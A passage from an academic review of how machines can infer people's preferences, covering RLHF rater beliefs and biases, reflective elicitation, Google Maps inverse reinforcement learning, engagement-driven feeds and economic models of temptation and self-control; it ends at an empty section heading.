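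Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should learn from behaviour instead of surveys, but their evidence doesn't quite support such a general rule. Urgency and effort had nearly the same average rank (2.06 and 2.18). The best weights came from the same choices they were used to predict, which gave them an advantage, yet they beat the survey weights by less than four percentage points. An average correlation near zero can also result from opposite effects cancelling out, for instance if some people want help with urgent emails and others insist on writing those themselves.

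People mentioned urgency in 20 per cent of the reasons they gave straight after a choice and in 66 per cent of their comments at the end. The researchers suggest this is because urgent emails are easier to remember and a deadline sounds more professional than a wish to avoid effort. However, each final comment covered nearly three times as many themes as each earlier reason, so urgency rose only from about 20 per cent to 24 per cent of all the themes mentioned.

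*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found much better self-knowledge in five studies with 1,144 people in total. In three of the studies, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices and compared its weights with the reported ones. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which made their weights easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them.

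In the other two choice studies, observers saw all of someone's choices and could earn money by guessing her weights correctly. They were less accurate than the person herself, which suggests that people were not just inferring their weights from their past choices.

Morris and colleagues named the attributes in every choice, whereas participants in the email study had to judge urgency and effort from a description. Morris's team also modelled each person separately and allowed for shortcuts. Only 40 per cent of participants weighed all the attributes and added the results, as the usual model assumes. The rest simplified, for example by considering a single attribute. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did the full calculation, which may have made people look less self-aware than they were. A learner with the wrong behavioural model could similarly treat a person's accurate account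 of her own choices as mistaken.

A person can also know what motivates her choice without approving of that motive. The first commuter could be right that she took the fast road to save time and still wish she cared less about saving time.

### Answers that depend on beliefs and biases

People's comparisons also depend on what they believe about the options. Suppose a self-driving car can take a commuter along a short road beside a cliff or a longer road inland. She may choose the cliff road if she trusts the car and the inland road if she doesn't, although she wants a quick, safe trip in both cases.

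*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such beliefs affect people's answers. One group watched a simulated car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely. A second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each with one faster clip and one more cautious clip. People who had watched the crash favoured caution more than those who had watched the good driving.

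The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The researchers recruited 259 people but analysed only 46 in each group, mostly because many failed the attention checks. They also counted only answers given with extreme confidence. This design doesn't require anyone to know the true reward, because it only looks for a difference between groups. It can't completely separate beliefs from preferences, though. People who had seen the crash wrote more critically about the car's safety, which suggests that their beliefs about the car had changed. But watching a crash might also make someone care more about safety for a while.

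If the explanation based on beliefs is right, a learner that ignores beliefs will infer that people prefer slow driving when they actually distrust the car. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative recordings of what the system currently does. They warn that a company could use the same technique to steer raters towards the answers it wanted by hiding the system's failures.

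To discount biased answers, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses an AI judge, which estimates the probability, D, that the answer a person chose reflects a cognitive bias. The learner then gives that answer its own rationality coefficient:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ sets how suspicious the judge must be before the discount takes effect, and k sets how sharply the discount increases around that point. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, an answer with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98. An answer with a D of 0.9 gets a β of 0.02, so it has almost no effect on what the learner infers.

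The researchers tested this method without human raters. They took questions with a correct answer and a typical biased one, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. After training on these labels with a fixed β, a language model answered about 1.7 per cent of the questions correctly. With the adjusted β it answered 67.6 per cent correctly, compared with 42.4 per cent before training. The method depended on the judge's ability to recognise each bias. For the four kinds of bias that the judge could barely detect, the improvement over a fixed β was at most one percentage point.

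A well-known question of this kind describes Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The judge can recognise this mistake without knowing what anyone wants, but the commuter's choice of road has no answer that is correct regardless of what she wants. The paper lists a strong tendency to choose immediate rewards among the biases that distort people's answers, so a judge built on that list might treat the commuter's Monday rush as an error, which is a normative assumption. The paper acknowledges the risk of paternalism, but argues that the method reinterprets answers only in situations where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally.

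### Does reflection change the answer?

A learner can help a person think before she answers, instead of discounting her hasty answers. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a system that asks people what they mean by a word such as "respectful". A participant watches an agent pick apples in orchards with different owners, and says whether its behaviour is respectful and why. A language model guesses which features she is relying on, suggests others she might have overlooked, and asks whether they matter to her. She can revise her earlier judgements in response. The system then asks about the example whose label is most uncertain, and uses the whole conversation to judge new examples on her behalf.

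The researchers tested the system on 21 people at the University of Waterloo, who each labelled 50 examples after the conversation. It predicted each person's own labels with an average accuracy of 68 per cent, on a measure where guessing gives 50. A version that used the person's judgements and explanations but left out the reflective dialogue scored 59 per cent. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The full system scored 65 per cent, the version without the dialogue 53 per cent, and a small neural network trained on 30 labels from each person 79 per cent. The reflective system had used only six examples, so it may be most useful when people have little time.

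This way of judging success lets participants decide for themselves what "respectful" means. But they labelled the examples after the conversation, and several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had changed their definition. The reflective version may have scored higher because it understood people better, or because they had adopted its suggestions, which only it had on record. Blair and colleagues didn't collect a full set of labels before the conversation, so they couldn't measure how far people's judgements moved.

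*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) studied reflection over ten days, in up to five half-hour sessions per person. It tested a browser extension of the same name for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos that adapts to what people watch. Users write down what they want to see more of or avoid. As they scroll, the extension prompts them to say whether a video fits one of these preferences, or suggests a new preference after they dislike something. It hides unwanted videos, inserts wanted ones, and plays matching videos in the background to influence YouTube's recommendations. Eight people used Compass, and seven used a version without prompts, in which they had to visit a separate page to change their preferences or realign the feed.

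Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times each on average, while the seven people without Compass made one refinement in total. Videos that matched what users had asked to see made up 49 per cent of the feed with Compass and 20 per cent without it. Compass users spent 59 per cent of their viewing time on such videos, compared with 21 per cent for the others. The researchers found no significant difference for content that people wanted to avoid.

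Much of this difference arose because the extension put matching videos into the feed. In both groups, these videos' share of viewing time was similar to their share of the feed, or only somewhat larger, so people mostly watched what the feed offered. The study by Barua and colleagues therefore shows that the extension can deliver what users ask for, but it gives weaker evidence that users were glad of it. Compass users felt more in control of their feeds. They also gave higher ratings for purposeful scrolling and time well spent, but these differences were not statistically significant in such a small group. Most of their preferences concerned topics, such as the history of the Beatles, and few concerned how long or how compulsively they watched. People may regret an hour of scrolling just as much when the videos match the topics they asked for.

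*Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) studied more serious decisions. Its 128 participants were considering a major change, such as leaving a job, having a child or moving to another country. Each participant wrote down their thoughts alone and then answered at least ten questions from one of two AI agents. The first agent tracked how much the participant had said about their feelings and values, their circumstances, and their past experience, and asked about whatever they had neglected. The second used the same language model and had the same general aims but kept no such record.

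The second agent drew people towards analytical language, including those who had begun by writing mostly about emotions. People who talked to the first agent tended to keep their original emphasis and add other considerations. Of this group, 72 per cent agreed that the agent's questions had helped them combine "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44 per cent of those who talked to the second agent.

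The measure of language favoured the first agent. The researchers counted words associated with each way of thinking and treated past-tense verbs as one sign of intuition, but the first agent was scripted to ask about emotions and about past experiences, which people naturally describe in the past tense. Tarvirdians and colleagues did not measure what people decided or whether they were later happy with it. Even so, two agents with the same aims led people to reflect in different terms. If one agent asked the commuter about costs and another asked about her feelings, she might reach different conclusions about which road she wants, both through reflection.

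### Preferences found or made

People asked to explain a choice can give reasons that had nothing to do with it. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online participants picked the better of two AI responses and then justified their choice. Four times per person, the justification page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants failed to notice 91 per cent of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected response, which contained factual errors, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

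Wu argues that people construct preferences like these while answering, so the setting shapes the result. Another possible explanation is that participants forgot which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, since the page showed one response without the other beside it. Some justifications matched the original choice, even though the person hadn't reported a swap. Forgetting a choice doesn't make it arbitrary, and people would probably notice a swap if the choice concerned their job or home.

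But a swap can have lasting effects. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people who had accepted a swapped photograph as their choice carried the false preference into later choices between faces. In others, secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote. The experimenters knew they had planted these preferences. After a reflective conversation, nobody knows whether a participant who adopts the system's suggestion about respect has recognised something she always cared about or picked up a new idea because it sounded reasonable.

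A different design could help to show whether reflection uncovers preferences or creates them. Researchers could record people's choices, randomly assign the participants to conversations in which the agent makes different suggestions, and ask them again some weeks later. If people reached similar conclusions whatever the agent had suggested, and kept to them, the reflection probably uncovered existing preferences. If their conclusions followed the suggestions, the conversation probably created them. None of the three studies of reflection did this, and in the study of respect the conversations lasted 16 minutes on average. Even agreement between the groups would not be conclusive, because agents built on similar language models could push everyone in the same direction.

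## Records of choices people make in daily life

Participants in an experiment know that a researcher is studying them, and they usually choose between options that the researcher made up. Bus companies, map services and film rental firms have records of choices that people made for their own reasons. Researchers who infer preferences from these records mostly judge the result by how well it predicts further choices. This test is sensible for forecasting what people will do, but a learner can pass it by predicting choices that people regret.

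### Bus engines and taxi routes

John Rust's 1987 study, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, examined the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher decided whether to keep a bus's old engine and risk a breakdown, or pay to replace it. Rust used ten years of monthly records for 104 buses to infer how Zurcher weighed these costs and to test whether his decisions were consistent with optimal planning. Rust also used the inferred costs to calculate how a change in the price of engines would affect the number of replacements.

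The economists' interpretation of noise fits this case well. Rust saw little more than each bus's mileage, but Zurcher's mechanics could tell him that an engine was knocking. When Zurcher replaced one engine at a lower mileage than another, he probably had a reason that wasn't in the records.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their 2008 algorithm on the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On average, the predicted route shared 79 per cent of its length with the route the driver took, compared with 72 per cent for a prediction based on travel time alone. Only 53 per cent of the algorithm's predictions matched at least nine tenths of the driver's route. Rawat and Rust say that the algorithm correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the paths that were not in its training data, but the figure in the original paper is the average overlap between predicted and actual routes.

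Later researchers applied adversarial IRL to taxi routes in Shanghai. Rawat and Rust think this worked because a turn reliably leads to the next road and because the researchers only wanted to reproduce the observed routes. Predicting how drivers would respond to a change in the roads would have been harder.

### Google Maps

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, fitted a reward function to 110 million trips. Each state was one of about 200 million road segments worldwide, and each action was a turn. The average car trip was 9.7 kilometres long and crossed about 100 segments. The researchers inferred a reward instead of copying the drivers because a copied policy needs separate instructions for every destination. Once each segment has a reward, ordinary route-finding software can plan a trip to anywhere.

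They tested the reward on 10 million trips from other dates. A recommended route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly.

| Route recommended for car trips worldwide | Exact matches with the route driven | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| Fastest route, with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| Best route under the inferred reward | 49.6% | 72.1% |

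The rise from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent is the lower end of the paper's "16-24% improvement in route quality". The upper end is for mopeds and scooters in nine test cities, where exact matches rose from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent. "Quality" here means agreement with what drivers did, and the study did not measure whether they were satisfied with their routes. All the trips came from people who had navigation switched on. Some of them probably took a road because the app suggested it, so the learner was partly trained on the app's own advice.

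The reward function has 360 million parameters, most of which each apply to a single road segment. In the nine test cities, a reward based only on general features, such as travel time and road type, matched 45.5 per cent of car trips. Adding a small neural network and the parameters for individual segments raised the share to 50.3 per cent.

Some of these numbers compensate for mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the learner gave that segment a large positive reward. This improved the recommendations, but it doesn't show that drivers especially like that road. If someone later corrected the map and left the bonus in place, the app would send too many drivers that way. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their method will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users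 want.

Barnes and colleagues also compared several behavioural models. The most accurate one assumed that drivers are noisily rational about the next ten segments and then follow the single best route to their destination. The researchers suggest that people may plan like this, by considering all the nearby options and approximating the rest. But this model beat maximum entropy IRL by only 0.2 percentage points for cars, which is weak evidence about how people plan.

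### Readers who can leave and servers who want to win

Some records allow a plausible assumption about part of the reward. *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (Lee, Sudhir and Wang, 2026) studied series such as online fiction, where a reader repeatedly decides whether to continue to the next episode or leave the story. It extended adversarial IRL to use the text of the chapters and treated leaving as the anchor action, with a reward of zero.

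Rawat and Rust report that a model fitted to one group accurately predicted how a second group responded to different conditions in a field experiment. This is a harder test than predicting further choices under the old conditions. Lee and his co-authors used the inferred rewards to compare ways of charging and found that a platform could earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free.

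A reader who pays after a cliffhanger may enjoy the next episode or may only want to end the suspense. If leaving then is unpleasant, a model that sets the reward for leaving to zero will overestimate how much the reader enjoys the next episode. The seller could still use the model to forecast the effect of a price change, just as the second commuter's record was enough to predict her response to a toll. But the seller couldn't tell from the forecast whether readers were glad they had paid.

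In professional tennis, the reward is clearer still. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) assumed that a server wants to win the game. They inferred how likely he thinks a serve to the receiver's left, right or body is to land in, and how likely he thinks he is to win the point if it does. The main analysis covered ten pairings of elite men, such as Rafael Nadal serving to Novak Djokovic, with about 1,000 to 2,400 serves each.

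In equilibrium, all three directions would give the server the same chance of winning the game. Otherwise he could do better by using one of them more often. Anderson and colleagues found that the chances were unequal for most pairings. They calculated that the best strategy would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent. The gain is large because small advantages accumulate over a game. A server who wins 55 per cent of points instead of 50 wins 62 per cent of games instead of 50. The calculation assumes that Djokovic would not adapt, and the researchers advise against using the strategy because a receiver would eventually learn it.

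They attribute most of the servers' mistakes to false beliefs rather than poor planning. These two causes are hard to tell apart even when the reward is known. Nadal won 79 per cent of his service games against Federer. A model in which he plans the whole game ahead can explain his serves only by giving him pessimistic beliefs, which imply that he would win 64 per cent. A model in which he considers only the current point fits his serves better, and its beliefs imply that he would win 81 per cent. Both models also assume that he cares only about winning. If he enjoyed hitting aces for their own sake, a researcher using either model could mistake this for overconfidence about his riskier serves.

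### Films that gather dust and limits on phone use

Records of daily choices don't show whether someone spent an evening well, but some show that people disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009), Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman analysed four months of records from an online DVD rental service. Customers chose films before they could watch them, and kept each disc as long as they liked. The researchers distinguished films that people feel they should watch, such as documentaries, from films they want to watch, such as action films.

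The same customer typically kept the "should" films longer. When the first of two films a customer rented was more of a "should" film than the second, the chance that the customer returned the second one first rose by 1.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 12 per cent. The effect is small, and a customer who kept a documentary longer might have been saving it for a quiet evening rather than avoiding it. The difference in how long customers kept the two kinds of film shrank as they gained experience with the service, which suggests that some of them had misjudged what they would feel like watching.

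These records don't show which of a person's conflicting choices was the mistake. Someone who rents a documentary and leaves it on the shelf for three weeks may have wanted to watch it but given in to temptation every night. Or she may have ordered it to feel cultured and then found that she doesn't like documentaries. A rental service that inferred her tastes from her orders would send her more documentaries, while one that inferred them from how quickly she returned films would send her more action films.

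A person who deliberately restricts her own future choices gives stronger evidence of a conflict, because someone who expected to agree with her later choices would have little reason to limit them. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran a randomised experiment with about 2,000 Android users. Some of them received an app that let them limit their future screen time, with no payment for doing so. This group used social media and the other targeted apps for 22 minutes (16 per cent) less per day.

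The researchers paid another group to use these apps less for a few weeks. The group kept using them less after the payments stopped, which suggests that their earlier use had reinforced a habit. The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. This figure depends on the normative assumption that use is excessive when it exceeds what the person would choose for herself in advance. On another view, the limits people set are mistaken because people underestimate how much they will enjoy a break spent on the apps.

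### Posts that people engage with and posts they want

Social media feeds usually choose posts based on users' behaviour. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and spending at least two minutes on it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether the algorithm showed people what they said they wanted.

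The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these in random order, without knowing which list each came from, and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

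Overall, people rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest ones, but for political tweets they rated its choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. Both differences are small. The algorithm had a larger effect on the tone of the feed. The tweets it chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the newest tweets first.

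Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed. It was also less hostile, but almost entirely because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without such attacks, hostility fell sharply.

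People therefore sometimes say that they want posts that attack their opponents. These answers may not reflect considered preferences, because giving a quick "yes", "no" or "indifferent" to each of about twenty tweets leaves little room for thought. The sample was younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall. The study also covered a single two-week period, so it can't show how people would feel after months with any of the three feeds.

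Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that the problem comes from training systems to predict behaviour, not just from one company's choice of signals. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict, and a system trained to predict behaviour will learn more about people's impulses than about their considered views. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) makes a related point with a model of users who have an impulsive and a reflective system. The political tweets fit Lerman's argument, but the overall ratings suggest that predicted engagement also captures a little of what people say they want.

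Lerman adds that a platform's recommendations change the behaviour it learns from. She describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people chose songs by unknown artists from a list ranked by earlier downloads. The researchers ran several copies of the site under identical conditions, and a song's popularity varied widely between them. Early downloads had moved some songs up the list, where more people noticed them. A learner that treated downloads as evidence of taste would have inferred a different set of tastes from each copy.

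### When predicting a choice is enough

Route choices are short and repeated, which gives a learner plenty of data and makes prediction easier, but this can't explain the difference between the two groups of studies, because people choose what to read on social media even faster and more often. Repetition helps people choose well only if they find out how their choices turned out. A driver who picks a slow road arrives late the same morning, but someone who scrolls for an hour never finds out how her evening would have gone otherwise. Even quick feedback may not be enough, since elite tennis players see the result of every serve and still seem to misjudge their chances.

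Agreement about what counts as a good outcome matters more. Zurcher's company wanted reliable buses at a low cost, and a tennis player wants to win, so researchers can compare behaviour with those goals and call the difference a mistake. They have no agreed goal for a feed or a film queue. What people engage with, what they say they want and limits set in advance can all point to different goals, and someone has to decide which one the machine should serve.

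Temptation makes this decision harder because it leads people to depart from their plans in a consistent direction. Random errors tend to cancel out over millions of trips, but a bias that most people share will look like a common preference. Better predictions then make the problem worse, because a feed that can predict which posts will keep someone up past midnight can show her such posts every night.

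The same kind of choice can belong to both groups. The first commuter's drive is short, repeated and easy to predict, and under the scoring used for Google Maps, recommending the fast road would count as correct on sixteen of her twenty days. The score would not reflect her decision on Sunday to take the scenic road. A navigation company could look for such conflicts by letting drivers block roads for the week ahead, as Allcott's team let people limit their use of apps. If she blocked the fast road on Sunday, the company would have evidence that she disagreed with her usual Monday choice. It would still have to decide what the app should do if she tried to lift the block on Monday morning.

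## Formal models that separate considered from momentary preference

An ordinary IRL learner fits a single reward function to the first commuter, so if she blocks the fast road on Sunday and tries to lift the block on Monday, the learner has to treat one of these actions as noise. Some economists and computer scientists have built models with two parts, one for what she wants on reflection and one for what tempts her in the moment. A learner that knows how the parts combine can try to infer both from her behaviour.

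### Preferences that reverse as the moment approaches

A constant discount factor can't produce a change of mind like hers. With γ at 0.9 a day, someone would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth 0.9 × $110 = $99 today. Delaying both payments by 30 days reduces their value by the same factor, so that person still prefers the earlier one.

Hyperbolic discounting instead divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient the person is. With k at 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so she takes $100 today. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 now and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

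*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) used this formula to infer preferences from the routes of imaginary walkers looking for lunch. Two of them, Alice and Beth, value a meal at a vegetarian café more than a doughnut, but the shortest way to the café goes past a doughnut shop.

Suppose k is 1 per step, a doughnut is worth 8, and the café is worth 14 but its reward comes three steps later. Five steps before the doughnut shop, the doughnut's discounted value is 8/6, or 1.33, and the café's is 14/9, or 1.56, so Alice sets off for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut's value is 8 and the café's is only 14/4, or 3.5, so she goes in.

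Alice is a naive planner, because she expects to weigh the options at the door as she does at the start. Beth is a sophisticated planner, who knows that she would give in at the door and takes a longer route to avoid it. If the detour adds one step, the café is worth 14/10, or 1.40, still more than the doughnut. With two extra steps, the café would be worth 1.27 and Beth would go straight for a doughnut.

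A learner given Alice's k and the value she places on a doughnut could infer from her route that the café is worth between 12 and 32 to her. Below 12 she would never have set off for it, and above 32 she would have walked past the shop. The learner built by Evans and colleagues is given neither number. It assigns probabilities to combinations of restaurant values, impatience, noise and beliefs about which places are open, and to whether the walker is naive, sophisticated or free of this bias. A few routes are rarely enough to determine all of these. For example, if a noodle shop on Beth's route has closed, she may have gone that way because she wanted noodles and didn't know it had closed.

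In one test, a walker ended up with doughnuts on two of three trips and took the long way to the café on the other. The learner estimated a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the café. A learner whose model left out hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as noise.

Evans and colleagues used human judgement as their standard. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café. The researchers count this as agreement with the learner, but their margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the result is also consistent with an even split.

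People's explanations depended on what they already knew. In another experiment, 120 people first saw evidence from two earlier trips that the walker liked the café best. They then rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. A further 71 people saw one of the routes without the earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the learner also scored those explanations higher. People seem to readily see a choice as a lapse once they have a view about what the person really wants, but are less likely to infer both from a single route. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

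### Asking for fewer options

Beth would be glad if the doughnut shop closed, which is evidence about her preferences that a record of her lunches can't provide. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) gives a similar example of someone who can choose when to complete a task and would rather pay a fixed tax on completing it, because the tax makes her less tempted to settle for a low payoff too soon. The paper shows that people may pay to make their own payoffs worse, but only if they expect to have self-control problems.

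*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) builds a theory on this idea. In its main example, a person chooses a restaurant in the morning and a meal there at lunchtime. She prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger, and she prefers a restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish to one that serves both. Someone who felt no temptation would not mind the extra option, because she could ignore it.

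Their model gives each option a commitment value, u, which is what it is worth when nothing else is available, and a temptation value, v. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = (the highest u + v on the menu) − (the highest v on the menu)

The person picks the option with the highest u + v. If that isn't the most tempting option, self-control lowers her utility by the difference in v between the most tempting option and the one she picks.

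Suppose that for the first commuter, the scenic road has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and the fast road has a u of 6. The table shows how much she values each set of open roads on Sunday.

| Roads open on Monday | If the fast road has a v of 3 | If the fast road has a v of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenic only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 7 (she takes the scenic road) | 6 (she takes the fast road) |
| Fast only | 6 | 6 |

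With the milder temptation, she takes the scenic road every Monday, so her driving shows no sign of conflict. Only her wish to block the fast road reveals that resisting it lowers her utility by 3 units. With the stronger temptation, she gives in, and leaving both roads open is no better for her than having only the fast one.

Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person's ranking of menus fits this formula if and only if it satisfies four axioms. Three adapt the usual assumptions about rational choice under risk. The fourth, set betweenness, requires that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then a menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. A learner with enough rankings can recover u from menus with one option, and v from how much a menu's value changes when one temptation replaces another. Few records contain such rankings, because people seldom choose between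 menus that differ only in one temptation, and the theory also requires menus of lotteries.

Set betweenness fails if temptations add up. Someone might cope with a choice between salad and crisps, or between salad and chocolate, but find a choice among all three worse than either. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge such cases and exclude them to keep the theory simple. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* argues that the axiom rules out plausible kinds of temptation that could matter in applications, and proposes weaker axioms.

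If the commuter's preferences on Sunday differ from her preferences on Monday, as in an older model by the economist Robert Strotz, then blocking a road helps one self at the other's expense. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model her preferences stay the same, so removing an unwanted temptation makes her unambiguously better off. Their paper *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002) argues that, in finite settings, the model covers all the behaviour that changing preferences can produce and also allows for self-control. We can't tell from behaviour that fits both models whether blocking the road helps her or only helps her Sunday self.

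### What a wish for commitment can show

People can also seem impatient because the future is uncertain. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), a legal paper on how people handle their personal data, points out that someone who foresees temptation will pay to restrict her later choices, whereas someone who discounts the future because it is uncertain wants to stay flexible so that she can respond to news. Offering people a way to commit can therefore help to distinguish temptation from uncertainty as the reason they seem impatient.

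The test can miss people who are tempted. A naive planner like Alice won't ask for help with a lapse she doesn't expect. A sophisticated planner may refuse help because it takes away too much flexibility. Suppose blocking the fast road saves the commuter 3 units of self-control on nine mornings out of ten, but on the tenth she has an urgent meeting and the block leaves her 40 units worse off. On average she would lose 1.3 units a morning, so she leaves the road open even though it tempts her every day.

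The test can also indicate temptation where there is none. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) reviews models in which people prefer smaller menus because they expect to regret the options they turned down, and adds its own, in which they expect to scrutinise their choice in hindsight. The commuter might block the fast road only to avoid wondering, in slow traffic by the lake, whether she should have taken it. The app would then be wrong to infer that the fast road tempts her, though she would still want it blocked.

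### Setting aside suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge what is good for a person from her choices alone, without a theory of what produced them. They describe each decision by the options available and its ancillary conditions. These are features of the situation that may affect her choice but should not matter to someone choosing on her behalf, such as when she decides, which option is the default, or an irrelevant number she has just seen. Hunger doesn't count as an ancillary condition, because it changes how much she will enjoy a meal even if someone else orders it.

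Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks one option above another if the person never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the ancillary conditions. Suppose the first commuter picks the scenic road when she decides on Sunday and the fast road when she decides on Monday, and never picks a muddy track when she has an alternative. Both roads rank above the track, but neither ranks above the other. A car that followed the rule would avoid the track but have no basis for choosing between the roads. They prove that the ranking has no cycles, and that any rule that ranked more pairs would overrule some of the person's choices.

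This caution makes the rule fragile when choices are noisy. If the commuter turned onto the muddy track once by mistake, the track would no longer rank below the roads. An analyst can fix this by removing suspect choices, such as those the commuter made while confused or manipulated, before applying the rule.

An analyst who removes the Monday choices will conclude that the scenic road is better for her, and one who removes the Sunday choices will conclude the opposite. Bernheim and Rangel give a reason for removing either set. Choosing in advance may protect her from lapses of self-control, but she may appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of her. They write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy" and prefer to leave the two roads unranked until someone can justify removing one set of choices.

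### Crisps, salad and session length

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan compare a social media platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the crisps in a bowl. The host might conclude that she loves crisps and refill it, when the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be right.

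In their model, an impulsive system 1 reacts to each post, and a reflective system 2 thinks ahead. Three numbers describe a feed:

- Value, v, is the average benefit that system 2 gets from a post while it is still interested.
- Span, q, is the probability that its interest survives each post.
- Moreishness, p, is the probability that a post draws system 1 straight on to the next one.

Each post also takes time that the user could have spent on something else, and we can set the worth of that time to 1. She watches 1 / (1 − q) posts on average before system 2 has had enough, and gains v − 1 from each. But she can leave only when a post fails to draw system 1 onwards, so she then watches another p / (1 − p) posts on average and loses 1 on each. This gives

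average session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − 1) / (1 − q) − p / (1 − p)

Two feeds can hold a user for equally long and do her very different amounts of good:

| | Science videos | Short clips |
|---|---|---|
| Value, v | 2 | 2 |
| Span, q | 8/9 | 5/6 |
| Moreishness, p | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Posts watched while interested | 9 | 6 |
| Posts watched after interest ends | 1 | 4 |
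| Session length | 10 | 10 |
| Net benefit | 8 | 2 |

A platform that measured only session length would rate the feeds equally, although the clips leave the user 6 units worse off than the videos do. She still visits the feed of clips, because system 2 decides whether to open the app and a benefit of 2 is better than nothing. On some evenings she will regret it. If she loses interest after one clip, she has gained 1 unit but then loses 4 on average.

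Suppose the platform makes the clips more moreish without changing their value or span. As p rises from 0 to 6/7, the average session doubles from 6 posts to 12, while her net benefit falls from 6 to zero. If p rises any further, system 2 expects to lose by visiting, and she stops using the app. The platform would see engagement climb steadily until she quit without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit.

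If moreish posts are also more enjoyable on reflection, the user's benefit can rise with session length at first and fall only later. Even a platform that cares only about her welfare can't tell from session length alone whether her benefit is rising or falling. It would need other evidence about the three numbers.

Engagement and benefit can diverge even when nobody is giving in to temptation. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always choose the option they value most. Most of them like popular items a little, and a few would love niche items. A click counts the same however much the user enjoys the result, so if few enough users love niche items, a platform that maximises clicks never offers them. In one calculation, starting with a mix of popular and niche items reduced engagement by 1.2 per cent and raised the benefit to users by 51 per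 cent. These users need a better selection, and protecting them from their impulses would not help.

### Return visits

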